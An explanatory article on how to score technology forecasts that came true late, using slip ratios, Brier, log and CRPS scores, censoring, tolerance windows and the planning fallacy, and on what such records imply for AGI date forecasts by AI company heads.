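# Technology forecasts that came true late: how to score them and what they imply for AGI dates

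## What a dated technology forecast claims

A dated technology forecast is a prediction that a machine or technique will be able to do a specific thing by a specific year. Many such forecasts fail outright, while others come true years after the predicted date, as happened with speech recognition and self-driving cars. In a 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of artificial intelligence research, predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in 1997, forty years after the lecture, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) recounts.

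In e-mails about where the prediction had appeared in print (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the lecture's forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that, in the same position, he would make them again. Conversable Economist concludes from the same lecture that people who know a field best can get so absorbed in its advances that they underestimate the difficulties.

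The heads of several AI companies now give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work. Like Simon and Newell, they are well informed and close to the research. Suppose forecasters in that position tend to name the right capability but the wrong year. How should that record affect belief in these AGI dates? Some people would move the dates later, some would move them earlier, and others would keep the central estimate but widen the range around it.

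A forecast's direction is its claim about whether a named capability will arrive, and its timing is the date it gives for that arrival. A late-but-right forecast has the right direction but too early a date.

### The four parts of a forecast

In an invented example, an engineer writes in 2010 that she is 80 percent sure a robot will fold a basket of mixed laundry in an ordinary home, without help, by 2015. The capability is laundry folding. The arrival criterion, the test for whether the capability has arrived, is that the basket is mixed, the home is ordinary and the robot has no help. The date is 2015 and the confidence is 80 percent. Each of these four parts can be right or wrong regardless of the others.

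If no such robot is ever built, perhaps because people switch to clothes that need no folding, her forecast was wrong about the capability and would have been wrong with any year. If a robot passes the whole test in 2025, she was wrong only about the date.

A vague criterion causes a different problem, because people can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether the forecast came true. Suppose that in 2015 a robot folds towels in a laboratory while a technician untangles them. Under the engineer's wording, that does not count. If she had written only that robots would fold laundry by 2015, her friends could claim success and her critics could deny it.

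Confidence is harder to judge from one case. Suppose a colleague also names 2015 but puts the chance at 20 percent. When the year ends without a robot, the colleague looks better, although both gave the same date. Checking the probabilities requires many forecasts. Of those a person makes at 80 percent, about four in five should come true on time. If a forecaster gives each of ten dated predictions a 20 percent chance and eight come true on schedule, the dates were good but the probabilities were too low.

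Real forecasts rarely have all four parts. Simon and Newell gave a capability and a date but no probability, and "world's chess champion" turned out to be a loose criterion, since the Kasparov match was not a title match. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a message to an internet mailing list, argued that IBM had built Deep Blue to beat one man and that it would probably have been eliminated in the preliminary rounds of a real championship, so the prediction was still a few years from coming true. A few years hardly matter after a forty-year wait, but for a forecast with a three-year lead, the same dispute could decide whether it came true on time or took twice as long as predicted.

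The chess grandmaster Yasser Seirawan cared even less about the exact year. In his part of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he admitted that he had expected Kasparov to win easily, then wrote that the human's defeat was inevitable whether it came in 1997 or 2007. He committed to the direction of progress but not its timing, though he did so after the match, when the claim no longer carried any risk.

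Some famous early forecasts lack a usable date. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many of them to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, points out that Simon gave no explicit timeline for his broadest claim in 1957, so it can never be late. Simon claimed that machines would come to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that the work ahead would take "five to 500 years", which is nearly as hard to prove wrong. The mathematician I. J. Good made a forecast specific enough to show how far off he was. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, provided that it came within a century at all, which he thought more likely than not. That gives a range of 13 to 30 years, or about 1972 to 1989.

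Anyone scoring a forecast also needs to check its wording. Writers often quote Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. But Muehlhauser found that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, so he may not have meant human-level AI. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying this.

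Until a capability arrives, a missed date alone cannot show whether a forecast was late or wrong about direction. In 2016 the engineer's laundry robot is overdue in either case. Evans, in *Not even wrong*, contrasts two kinds of early failure. The Newton, a handheld computer, and the virtual reality headsets of the 1980s and 1990s came too early, but steady improvement in chips would predictably make such devices useful. The Bell Rocket Belt flew for 21 seconds and burned almost a litre of fuel per second, and no foreseeable development would have let a person carry enough fuel for half an hour. Evans concludes that neither "it doesn't work" nor "people always say that" has any predictive value. A prediction needs a theory of what would have to change. A forecaster's past success with other technologies may affect how far to trust that theory, but it cannot replace it.

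### Lead time, slip and slip ratio

Three numbers describe how late a forecast was. The lead time is the years between the day someone makes the forecast and the date it names. The slip is the years between the date named and the date of arrival. The slip ratio is the actual wait divided by the predicted lead time:

slip ratio = (year of arrival − year of forecast) ÷ (year named − year of forecast)

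If a forecaster predicts in 2010 that a capability will arrive in 2015, and it arrives in 2025, the lead time is 5 years and the slip is 10 years. The actual wait is 15 years, so the slip ratio is 15 ÷ 5 = 3, meaning the capability took three times as long as the forecaster expected.

Forecasts with the same slip can have different ratios. A forecast made in 1995 for 2015, with the same arrival in 2025, also slips by 10 years, but its ratio is only 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5. A capability that arrives early has a negative slip and a ratio below 1.

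The chess forecast had a lead time of 10 years but took 40 to come true, a slip of 30 years and a ratio of 4. According to Gobet's obituary, *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, Simon liked to point out that 30 years instead of 10 was a rather small error factor. That comparison gives a ratio of 3 instead of 4 because it uses the slip, not the full wait.

A capability that never arrives has no slip or slip ratio. One that is overdue but still pending has a minimum for each, and both minimums grow every year. A mean slip ratio calculated only from capabilities that have arrived therefore leaves out every forecast that got the direction wrong and every forecast still pending.

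### Moving a date and widening a range

A date distribution describes what most people believe about a future technology better than a single year does. It spreads probability over many possible arrival dates, including "never". Suppose someone at the end of 2026 gives a capability a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2032, 50 percent by 2038 and 75 percent by 2050. The remaining 25 percent covers later years and "never". The year at the 50 percent mark, here 2038, is the median. The table shows three ways a forecaster's record might change this distribution. The numbers are invented.

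| Belief | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 2032 | 2038 | 2050 |
| Moved later | 2035 | 2044 | 2062 |
| Moved earlier | 2030 | 2034 | 2042 |
| Widened | 2029 | 2038 | 2074 |

In the example, moving the belief later means multiplying every wait by 1.5, so the median wait grows from 12 years to 18. Moving it earlier means cutting every wait by a third. Widening it keeps the median at 2038 but moves the outer years from half and twice the median wait to a quarter and four times that wait.

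Widening a forecast spreads it in both directions, though it is easily mistaken for moving the date later. In the table, widening adds 24 years at the far end, but it also makes the 25 percent mark earlier, moving it from 2032 to 2029. A person who widens therefore has to take early arrival more seriously than before. The late side stretches further because the wait cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit.

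All three are changes from a starting belief, so "later" and "earlier" mean little without one. Suppose a company head predicts that a capability will arrive in 2030. Anna takes the date at face value, and Ben expects 2070. Both then study the same record of late-but-right forecasts. Anna moves to 2036 because the dates in the record ran late. Ben moves to 2055 because the capabilities in the record arrived, and he had doubted that this one would. They agree about the record even though they moved in opposite directions, and their dates are now 19 years apart instead of 40.

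What went into the starting belief also matters. If Anna had already added some years to the company head's date to allow for the usual optimism, adding more for the same reason would count the evidence twice. Ben may assign some probability to "never". If the record persuades him to move some of that probability to actual years, his median date can become earlier even though he has learned nothing about the speed of progress.

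### What AGI means, and why leaders' dates are hard to compare

There is no agreed criterion for when AGI has arrived. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, use the term mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead require a system to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score systems on ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning and long-term memory, using tasks adapted from human psychological tests, and count a score of 100 percent as AGI. They scored GPT-4 (2023) at 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) at 57 percent. This test has the advantage that outsiders can apply it, but it excludes economic value by design, so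 it could give a different arrival year from RAND's definition.

The company heads differ at least as much. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic describes "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, with no body. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind requires more. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he included every human cognitive capability, up to inventing a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill. A system that runs in a data centre could therefore meet Amodei's description but not Hassabis's. If Hassabis names a later year than Amodei, he does not necessarily expect slower progress.

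Forecasters also state their confidence in terms that are hard to compare. Amodei sees a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that Hassabis broadly expects AGI around 2030 and sees 2029 as possible. Neither gives a numerical probability for his dates.

A forecast's date also depends on which event it refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when widespread products use it, and when it measurably affects society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Wording alone can move survey answers by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND report cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans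 at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different dates.

A company may also have its own reasons to prefer one definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the leading laboratories' working definitions follow their own roadmaps, and that the same system can count as AGI or not depending on the test. For example, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). At the same briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and did not formally declare that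 OpenAI had achieved it, according to an account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

Others think the date has already passed. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, cites Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who announced with Peter Norvig in 2023 that AGI had arrived. He distinguishes generality from level of skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

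A company head might have forecast in 2020 that AGI would arrive in 2026. By Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's test, it arrived in 2023, three years early, giving a slip ratio of 0.5. If Astra counts as AGI, the forecast was on time and the ratio is 1. By Hassabis's test, AGI has not yet arrived, and if it arrives in 2030, the ratio will be 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7.

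## Rules for scoring a forecast that came true late

People who agree on the year a capability arrived can still disagree about how much credit a late forecast deserves. A scoring rule sets that credit by turning a forecast and an outcome into a number. Some rules give a forecast that came true ten years late the same score as one that never came true. Others give it a better score than a sceptic's forecast of "never", but only if the scorer waits long enough.

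### Strict deadlines, partial credit and grace periods

The simplest rule is a strict deadline. A forecast scores 1 if the capability arrives by the named year and 0 if it does not, and a forecaster's record is the share of hits:

hit rate = hits ÷ forecasts graded

This rule gives credit only to forecasts that come true on time. A forecast of a laundry-folding robot by 2015 scores 0 whether the robot arrives in 2016, in 2060 or never. The rule also rewards distant deadlines, since forecasters who choose their own dates can raise their hit rate by naming 2100. It therefore works best when all the forecasts have the same short lead time.

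The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, meets that condition. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them as hits, partials or misses. Of the 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses, a strict hit rate of 48 percent. Half credit for partials raises the score to 57 percent:

score = (hits + ½ × partials) ÷ forecasts graded = (33 + 6.5) ÷ 69

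The scoring rule also changes which year looks worst. Under a strict deadline, 2025 is worst, with 2 hits out of 10, compared with 3 out of 8 for 2018. Giving half credit for partials raises 2025 to 45 percent, because five of its forecasts were partials, and 2018 becomes the worst at 44 percent.

The report's authors score a forecast as "partial" when it had the right direction but failed a specific condition, such as the right trend with the wrong company. They give no credit to a forecast that comes true late. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. They also marked as a miss their 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model, which came true soon afterwards.

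The State of AI Report says its misses have "timing, more than direction" in common. It still defends its one-year deadline on the grounds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". If all 23 misses had come true later and earned half credit, the score would be 74 percent. The real figure would be lower because some misses were wrong about direction, including a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off. The report also grades its own forecasts and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial grades.

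A grace period gives credit specifically for lateness. One version reduces the credit steadily with each year of slip:

credit = 1 − (slip ÷ grace period), but never less than 0

With a grace period of five years, a capability that arrives two years late scores 0.6. A fixed grace period favors short forecasts over long ones, so a scorer might instead accept any forecast with a slip ratio of up to 1.5. A five-year forecast would get two and a half extra years, and a twenty-year forecast would get ten. Simon and Newell's chess forecast, with a ratio of 4, would still fail.

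Other scorers give a late forecast no credit and record the kind of error instead. Every year, the roboticist Rodney Brooks reviews the predictions he has attached dates to and separates those that were too optimistic from those that were too pessimistic. If a forecast describes a whole course of progress, a scorer can divide the actual speed of progress by the forecast speed to get a pace multiplier.

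### Brier and log scores for "by year X"

Deadline rules ignore how confident the forecaster was. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the capability arrived by the deadline and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. The engineer gave her robot an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2015, and her colleague gave it 20 percent. When 2015 ends without a robot, her score is 0.8² = 0.64 and his is 0.2² = 0.04.

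The log score uses only the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

The engineer left a 20 percent chance of no robot, so her penalty is −ln(0.2), or about 1.6. Her colleague's is about 0.2.

The Brier and log scores differ most for people who are nearly certain. A failed forecast made at 99 percent has a Brier score of 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible. Its log penalty is 4.6, and that penalty has no upper limit. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus compares 99 percent with 99.9 percent. The extra confidence reduces the log penalty by 0.009 if the forecast is right and increases it by 2.3 if it is wrong.

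Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Many rules that sound reasonable fail this test. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, with higher scores being better. The chance of rolling a six with a fair die is about 17 percent. Under this rule, someone who says 17 percent can expect a score of about 0.72, but someone who says 5 percent can expect 0.80, so forecasters do better by exaggerating.

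A proper score on a single deadline still does not distinguish a late forecast from a wrong one. The engineer's Brier score for 2015 stays at 0.64 even if the robot arrives a week after the deadline. Scoring several deadlines helps. Suppose she had also given a 90 percent chance by 2020 and 95 percent by 2030, while her colleague gave 30 and 40 percent. If the robot arrives in 2025, he does better on 2015 and 2020, but she does better on 2030, with a score of 0.0025 against his 0.36. His total over the three deadlines is still lower, and therefore better, at 0.49 against about 1.45. Adding enough deadlines after 2025 would put her ahead, so the result depends on which deadlines the scorer picks.

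### CRPS on a date distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids picking deadlines by using all of them. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible date, as Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) explain in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − arrived(t))² dt

Here F(t) is the probability the forecaster gave to arrival by time t, and arrived(t) is 0 before the capability arrives and 1 from then on. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between the two over time, so it is measured in years. If the forecaster was certain of a single year, the CRPS is the number of years between that year and the arrival, which for a late arrival is the slip.

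In this example, three forecasters predict when a capability will arrive, and it arrives in 2030. A is certain it will arrive in 2020, B is certain it will not arrive by 2050, and C spreads the probability evenly from 2020 to 2050. The table gives each forecaster's total penalty since 2020, by scoring date.

| Scored in | A: certain of 2020 | B: certain it will not come by 2050 | C: spread evenly |
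|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2030 | 10 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2040 | 10 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 2050 | 10 | 20 | 3.3 |

A's penalty grows by a full year for each year from 2020 to 2030, then stops growing. B's penalty is zero until 2030 and grows by a full year for each year afterwards. C's penalty is tiny at 2025, because C gave only a one-in-six chance of arrival by then. After 2030 it grows more slowly than B's, because C always gave the capability some chance of having arrived.

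In 2025, A has a penalty and B has none. Their penalties become equal in 2040, when the time since the arrival matches the time between A's date and the arrival. By 2050, A's penalty is half of B's. The same arithmetic applies to chess. If Simon and Newell were certain of 1967, their penalty stopped growing at 30 years when Deep Blue won in 1997. For someone who was certain in 1957 that no computer would ever win, the penalty started growing in 1997 and reaches 30 years only around 2027.

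C does better than A and B in 2050 because it placed probability near 2030, but a forecaster certain of a single year within about 3.3 years of 2030 would have a lower penalty than C. CRPS therefore rewards a precise date if it is nearly right, and a wide range if the forecaster could not have done better.

The log score also works for dates, as −ln f(T), where f(T) is the probability density the forecaster put on the actual arrival date T. A and B gave that date no probability, so both get an infinite penalty and the score cannot rank one above the other. C gave each year a one-in-thirty chance and gets a penalty of 3.4. Metaculus prevents infinite penalties by adding a small uniform density to every date forecast.

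The log score also gives no credit for probability placed near the actual date. One forecaster might put 99 percent on 2029 and 1 percent on 2030, while another puts 99 percent on 2049 and 1 percent on 2030. If the capability arrives in 2030, both get a log penalty of 4.6, but their CRPS penalties are about 1 year and 19 years. Pic and colleagues report that this is a common criticism of the log score. The log score is more useful for checking whether forecasters ruled out something that then happened.

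CRPS measures lateness in years, so a ten-year slip gets the same penalty after a five-year forecast as after a twenty-year forecast. A scorer who cares about proportions can apply it to the logarithm of the wait instead. Pic and colleagues show that a proper rule stays proper when the scorer transforms the forecast and the outcome in the same way. For a single named year, the penalty is the absolute value of the logarithm of the slip ratio, so a capability that takes twice as long as predicted gets the same penalty as one that takes half as long.

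### Scoring before everything has arrived

Most lists of technology forecasts include some that are still pending, and scoring only the capabilities that have arrived gives misleading results. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) show why in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They simulated the failure times of 10,000 products, where each time was the sum of three random waits. One invented forecaster, Hannah, knew the first two waits and the distribution of the third. Another, Penny, knew the same two waits but expected the third to be half as long, on average, as it really was.

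After four months, about 21 percent of the products had failed. When Taggart and colleagues scored only those, Penny had the lower average penalty, 0.24 against Hannah's 0.32, even though Hannah's forecasts were as good as her information allowed. Products that fail early tend to have short waits, so scoring only those products favors anyone who expects short waits. For the same reason, scoring only technologies that have already arrived favors people who name early dates.

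Taggart and colleagues solve this by keeping every forecast in the list and adding up the CRPS only to a fixed date, as in the 2025 row of the table above. With a six-month cut-off, Hannah scored better than Penny, 0.23 to 0.28. The cut-off still affects how imperfect forecasters rank. Taggart and colleagues also compared a forecaster who knew only the first wait but made no systematic error with one who knew two waits but overestimated the third. The better-informed forecaster led with a six-month cut-off, but the other led with a twelve-month one.

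The scorer has to choose the cut-off without looking at the results. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. The answer can become "yes" on any day but "no" only at the end. If scoring stopped as soon as someone landed, forecasters could improve their scores by saying nearly 100 percent at first and lowering the number later. Metaculus therefore counts every day up to the planned closing date, even if someone lands earlier.

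A cut-off score also does not distinguish between forecasts that differ only after the cut-off. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, apply the cut-off to the forecast as well as the outcome, which merges all later dates into "not yet". In 2026, someone certain of 2060 therefore scores the same as someone certain of "never". When Jonkers and colleagues tested scores that fill in the missing years using each forecaster's own probabilities, some ranked the forecasts in the wrong order.

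Scoring needs some kind of cut-off if forecasters can answer "never". If someone gives "never" a 20 percent chance and the capability arrives, their F(t) stays at or below 0.8, so their penalty grows by at least 0.2² = 0.04 each year after the arrival, without limit.

### The double penalty

Weather forecasters face a similar problem when a storm arrives at a different time or place than they predicted. If a forecaster predicts rain at noon and it falls at three, an hour-by-hour comparison counts a false alarm at noon and a miss at three. Someone who predicted a dry day gets only the miss. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* (2026) notes that it makes forecasting no event score better than forecasting one slightly out of place.

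Owens (2018), in *Time-window approaches to space-weather forecast metrics*, gives an example from 655 hours in October and November 2006, when spacecraft near Earth recorded three bursts of fast solar wind. A computer model produced all three at roughly the right strength, but between 0.7 and 2.2 days early. Owens compared the model's output with a flat forecast that always gave the average speed. He counted any hour with wind above 500 kilometres per second as an event, and the flat forecast never predicted one.

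| | Model with early bursts | Flat forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hours correctly forecast as events | 68 | 0 |
| Missed hours | 124 | 192 |
| False alarms | 109 | 0 |
| Total errors | 233 | 192 |

The flat forecast has the fewest total errors, but it would be useless to anyone preparing for a burst. Owens accepts the count as fair within its limits, but warns that this kind of scoring can favour overly conservative forecasts. A developer who tuned a model to minimise these errors could end up with a nearly flat forecast.

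Technology forecasts suffer the same penalty if the scorer asks, for each year, whether the technology will arrive in that year. A is wrong about 2020 and again about 2030, for a total Brier score of 2. B is wrong only about 2030 and scores 1. C gave every year one chance in thirty and scores 0.97, barely better than B. A's score remains the worst of the three however long the scorer waits.

CRPS avoids this result because it scores forecasts on whether the capability has arrived *by* each date. This is the better test for arrivals that last. A forecast of rain at noon is no use at three if the rain has stopped, but a technology usually stays once it has arrived, so A is right and B is wrong in every year from 2030 onwards.

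### Tolerance windows

Meteorologists responded to the double penalty with methods that give credit for near misses. Ebert (2009), in *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts*, points out that forecasters already allow for errors in their models. They may know from experience that a model predicts the location of rain to within 40 to 70 kilometres and its timing to within an hour or two. The methods she describes compare forecasts and observations within a window of space and time, then repeat the comparison with wider windows.

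Scoring methods that allow for near misses differ in what counts as a good forecast. One method counts a hit when at least one forecast event is close to the observed one. Another, the fractions skill score, compares the share of each window covered by forecast events with the share covered by observed events. Ebert applied this score to a forecast of storms near Brisbane in 2008 that she had judged to be good but that scored poorly point by point. For heavy rain, the forecast was useful at scales of 45 kilometres and above.

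Owens adapted the fractions skill score to time. For each window, he compared the fraction of hours above the speed threshold in the forecast with the fraction observed, then compared the average squared error with that of the flat forecast:

skill = 1 − (forecast's error ÷ flat forecast's error)

With one-hour windows, the model had a skill of −0.21, worse than the flat forecast. It became better than the flat forecast at windows of around 20 hours, and its skill reached 0.2 at 45 hours. The average timing error was about 37 hours, so the model started to look useful at windows of roughly that size.

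For a technology forecast, the method slides a window along the calendar one year at a time and compares A's forecast of 2020 with a forecast of "never". If the window is at least ten years wide, A is wrong in 20 positions: ten that include 2020 but not 2030, and ten that include 2030 but not 2020. The "never" forecast is wrong in every position that includes 2030, when the technology arrived, and the number of those positions equals the window's width in years. A's skill is therefore 1 − 20 ÷ width, which is 0 for a 20-year window and 0.5 for a 40-year window.

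In general, a late forecast of a single arrival scores better than a forecast of "never" only when the window is more than twice as wide as the slip. The chess forecast would need a window of over 60 years. Reporting this width shows readers how the forecast could have been used. A factory planner might need dates accurate to within five years, while a pension planner could use dates accurate to within thirty.

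Owens describes another approach that may suit technology lists better. He paired each forecast burst with an observed one and reported the timing errors separately. A scorer could likewise match technology predictions with arrivals, report the timing error for each pair, and count the predictions with no matching arrival and the arrivals nobody predicted. This keeps direction and timing separate.

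A window can be too wide, and Ebert notes that widening it makes false alarms easier as well as hits. A magazine that predicts a hundred technologies will match many arrivals within a thirty-year window, so its predictions that match nothing have to count against it. Windows also do not fully remove the advantage of vague forecasts. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score* (2026) finds that the fractions skill score still tends to favour more uniform forecasts.

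### The "off on timing" defence

When nobody has agreed in advance on a tolerance for lateness, forecasters tend to supply their own. For almost twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to put probabilities on political and economic outcomes, such as whether a government would lose power, keep it or grow stronger. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) compares their forecasts with what happened. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book lists seven ways the experts defended failed forecasts, including that the forecast was right except for its timing, that it had nearly come true, and that an unlikely shock had intervened.

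Tetlock divided his experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and criticise themselves more. Hedgehogs forecast worse, relied more on these defences and learned less from failure. After a wrong forecast, hedgehogs changed their beliefs by 19 percent of the amount that probability theory required given their earlier statements, while foxes changed theirs by 59 percent. After a correct forecast, hedgehogs made 80 percent of the required change.

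A self-serving defence can still be true, so Tetlock recalculated the scores to allow for the experts' complaints. LeCompte reports that adjusting for question difficulty improved both groups' scores but left the hedgehogs behind the foxes. Adjusting for disputes about what had really happened did not help the hedgehogs catch up either, since foxes raised such disputes about as often. Partial credit for claimed near misses narrowed the gap, because hedgehogs had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly large amounts of credit closed it.

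In an invented example, a hedgehog and a fox each make 100 forecasts. The hedgehog has 40 hits and claims 30 near misses, while the fox has 55 hits and claims 15. If near misses get half credit, the hedgehog scores 55 points and the fox 62.5. Their scores are equal only if near misses get full credit.

Tetlock's result does not prove that timing excuses are usually false. The credit covered near misses in general, and his questions were about politics and economics, where a government that survives one crisis may fall in another for unrelated reasons. Some hedgehogs argued that the questions covered too short a period to show the long-term trends they had identified. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, gives the reply that hedgehogs held such different ideologies that only a few of them could be right about those trends. That reply is weaker when forecasters all predict the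 same technology, because they can all be right about its direction.

Collins notes that the experts often pleaded near misses for themselves, but almost none of them said a rival's failed prediction should be excused for the same reason. A fair grace period has to cover everyone, so if an enthusiast who said "by 2030" gets credit for an arrival in 2033, a sceptic who said "not before 2030" should get the same credit for an arrival in 2027.

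The defence is legitimate when the forecaster stated a maximum delay in advance. Suppose the engineer had written in 2010 that she expected her robot by 2015, and that if it hadn't arrived by 2020, she had misjudged how hard the problem was. She would then get credit for being late but right if the robot arrived in 2018, but not if it arrived in 2025. I. J. Good's 1959 guess of 13 to 30 years included such a limit. Simon called 30 years instead of 10 a small error factor after the fact, when he could have excused almost any delay.

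A forecaster can state the allowance for delay more exactly by giving a probability distribution over dates. If the engineer thinks her robot has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2015 and a 90 percent chance by 2020, CRPS already gives her credit for the probability she put on the years in between, so she doesn't need to argue afterwards that she was only wrong about the timing.

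## The case for moving AGI dates later

The case for moving AGI dates later is that well-informed enthusiasts have usually named dates that were too early. The heads of AI companies are well-informed enthusiasts, so anyone who uses their dates should add the usual delay. Similarly, if a builder's last ten kitchens each took about twice as long as he quoted, a customer who hears "four weeks" should plan for eight. She doesn't need to know what will go wrong this time, or to think the builder dishonest.

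In *Predicting too early is as bad as not predicting at all*, the designer Don Norman recalls predicting in 1998 that digital cameras would dominate photography, which took about ten more years. He calls his timing "horrible" and considers such predictions worthless in practice. A reader who knew that he tended to predict too early could have got some use out of them by moving the dates later.

That only works if the lateness has a cause that still operates, and if someone can measure it.

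### The planning fallacy

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that their earlier projects ran late. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) called this the planning fallacy and attributed it to an "internal approach", in which planners think about the parts of the current job and ignore how long similar jobs took. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather stays good. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be large. With ten independent problems, each with a 5 percent chance, that chance is about 40 percent.

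Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would submit them. Four had still not submitted two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, a slip ratio of about 1.6. Only 30 percent of the students finished by the date they predicted. The students had also predicted how long they would take if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Those predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished by their own worst-case date.

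The predictions were still useful, because students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. They could tell a short job from a long one but misjudged the number of days, and a correction can fix that kind of error.

In a second experiment, students expected to finish a piece of schoolwork in 5.8 days and took 10.7. They had been 74 percent sure of their dates on average, but only 37 percent met them. Telling some of them that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference. In a third, students spoke their thoughts aloud as they made a prediction. Plans for the task made up 71 percent of these thoughts, possible obstacles 3 percent and past problems 1 percent. When the students explained why they had once finished late, they gave causes that were more temporary and specific than those they gave for a friend's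 lateness, so they had less reason to expect another delay.

A company head who describes the remaining steps to AGI is also describing a plan, and could underestimate how long it will take, as the students did with their theses. But students control most of what goes into a thesis, while AGI may depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. The experiments therefore support moving AGI dates later, but they are weak evidence about how much later.

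### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was an "external approach", which means asking how long such projects usually take. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done from the same stage. He said that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he saw no reason to think that this team was better. It finished eight years later, a slip ratio between 3.2 and 5.3 depending on whose guess one uses. The expert had already known about the other teams when he made his own first guess, but he had ignored them.

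Reference class forecasting turns the reasoning behind the expert's second answer into a procedure. The forecaster picks a set of similar past projects (the reference class), works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg suggests that transport projects go over budget because of honest optimism or deliberately rosy forecasts by people competing for funds. He argues that bad data cannot explain the overruns, because the resulting errors should be too high about as often as too low and should shrink as the data improve. Costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20 percent for roads, and the forecasts did not improve over the 70 years his data cover. Both optimism and the competition for funds may affect forecasts by a company head who is raising money for data centres. A correction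 based on past outcomes works whichever one is responsible.

British transport planners have used such corrections since 2004. Under guidance for the UK Department for Transport, planners of a new motorway add 15 percent to their cost estimate if they accept a 50 percent risk of going over budget, and 32 percent if they accept only a 20 percent risk. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) extended the method to schedules. It defines a schedule overrun as the slip ratio (actual time divided by planned time) minus 1. Overruns averaged 28 percent for rail and IT projects and 20 percent for roads. One rail project in five took more than 1.6 times as long as planned. The median IT project finished on schedule, so the IT average was due to a minority of very late projects.

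Kahneman and Tversky did not want to throw away the expert's own estimate. They proposed moving it part of the way towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (expert's estimate − class average)

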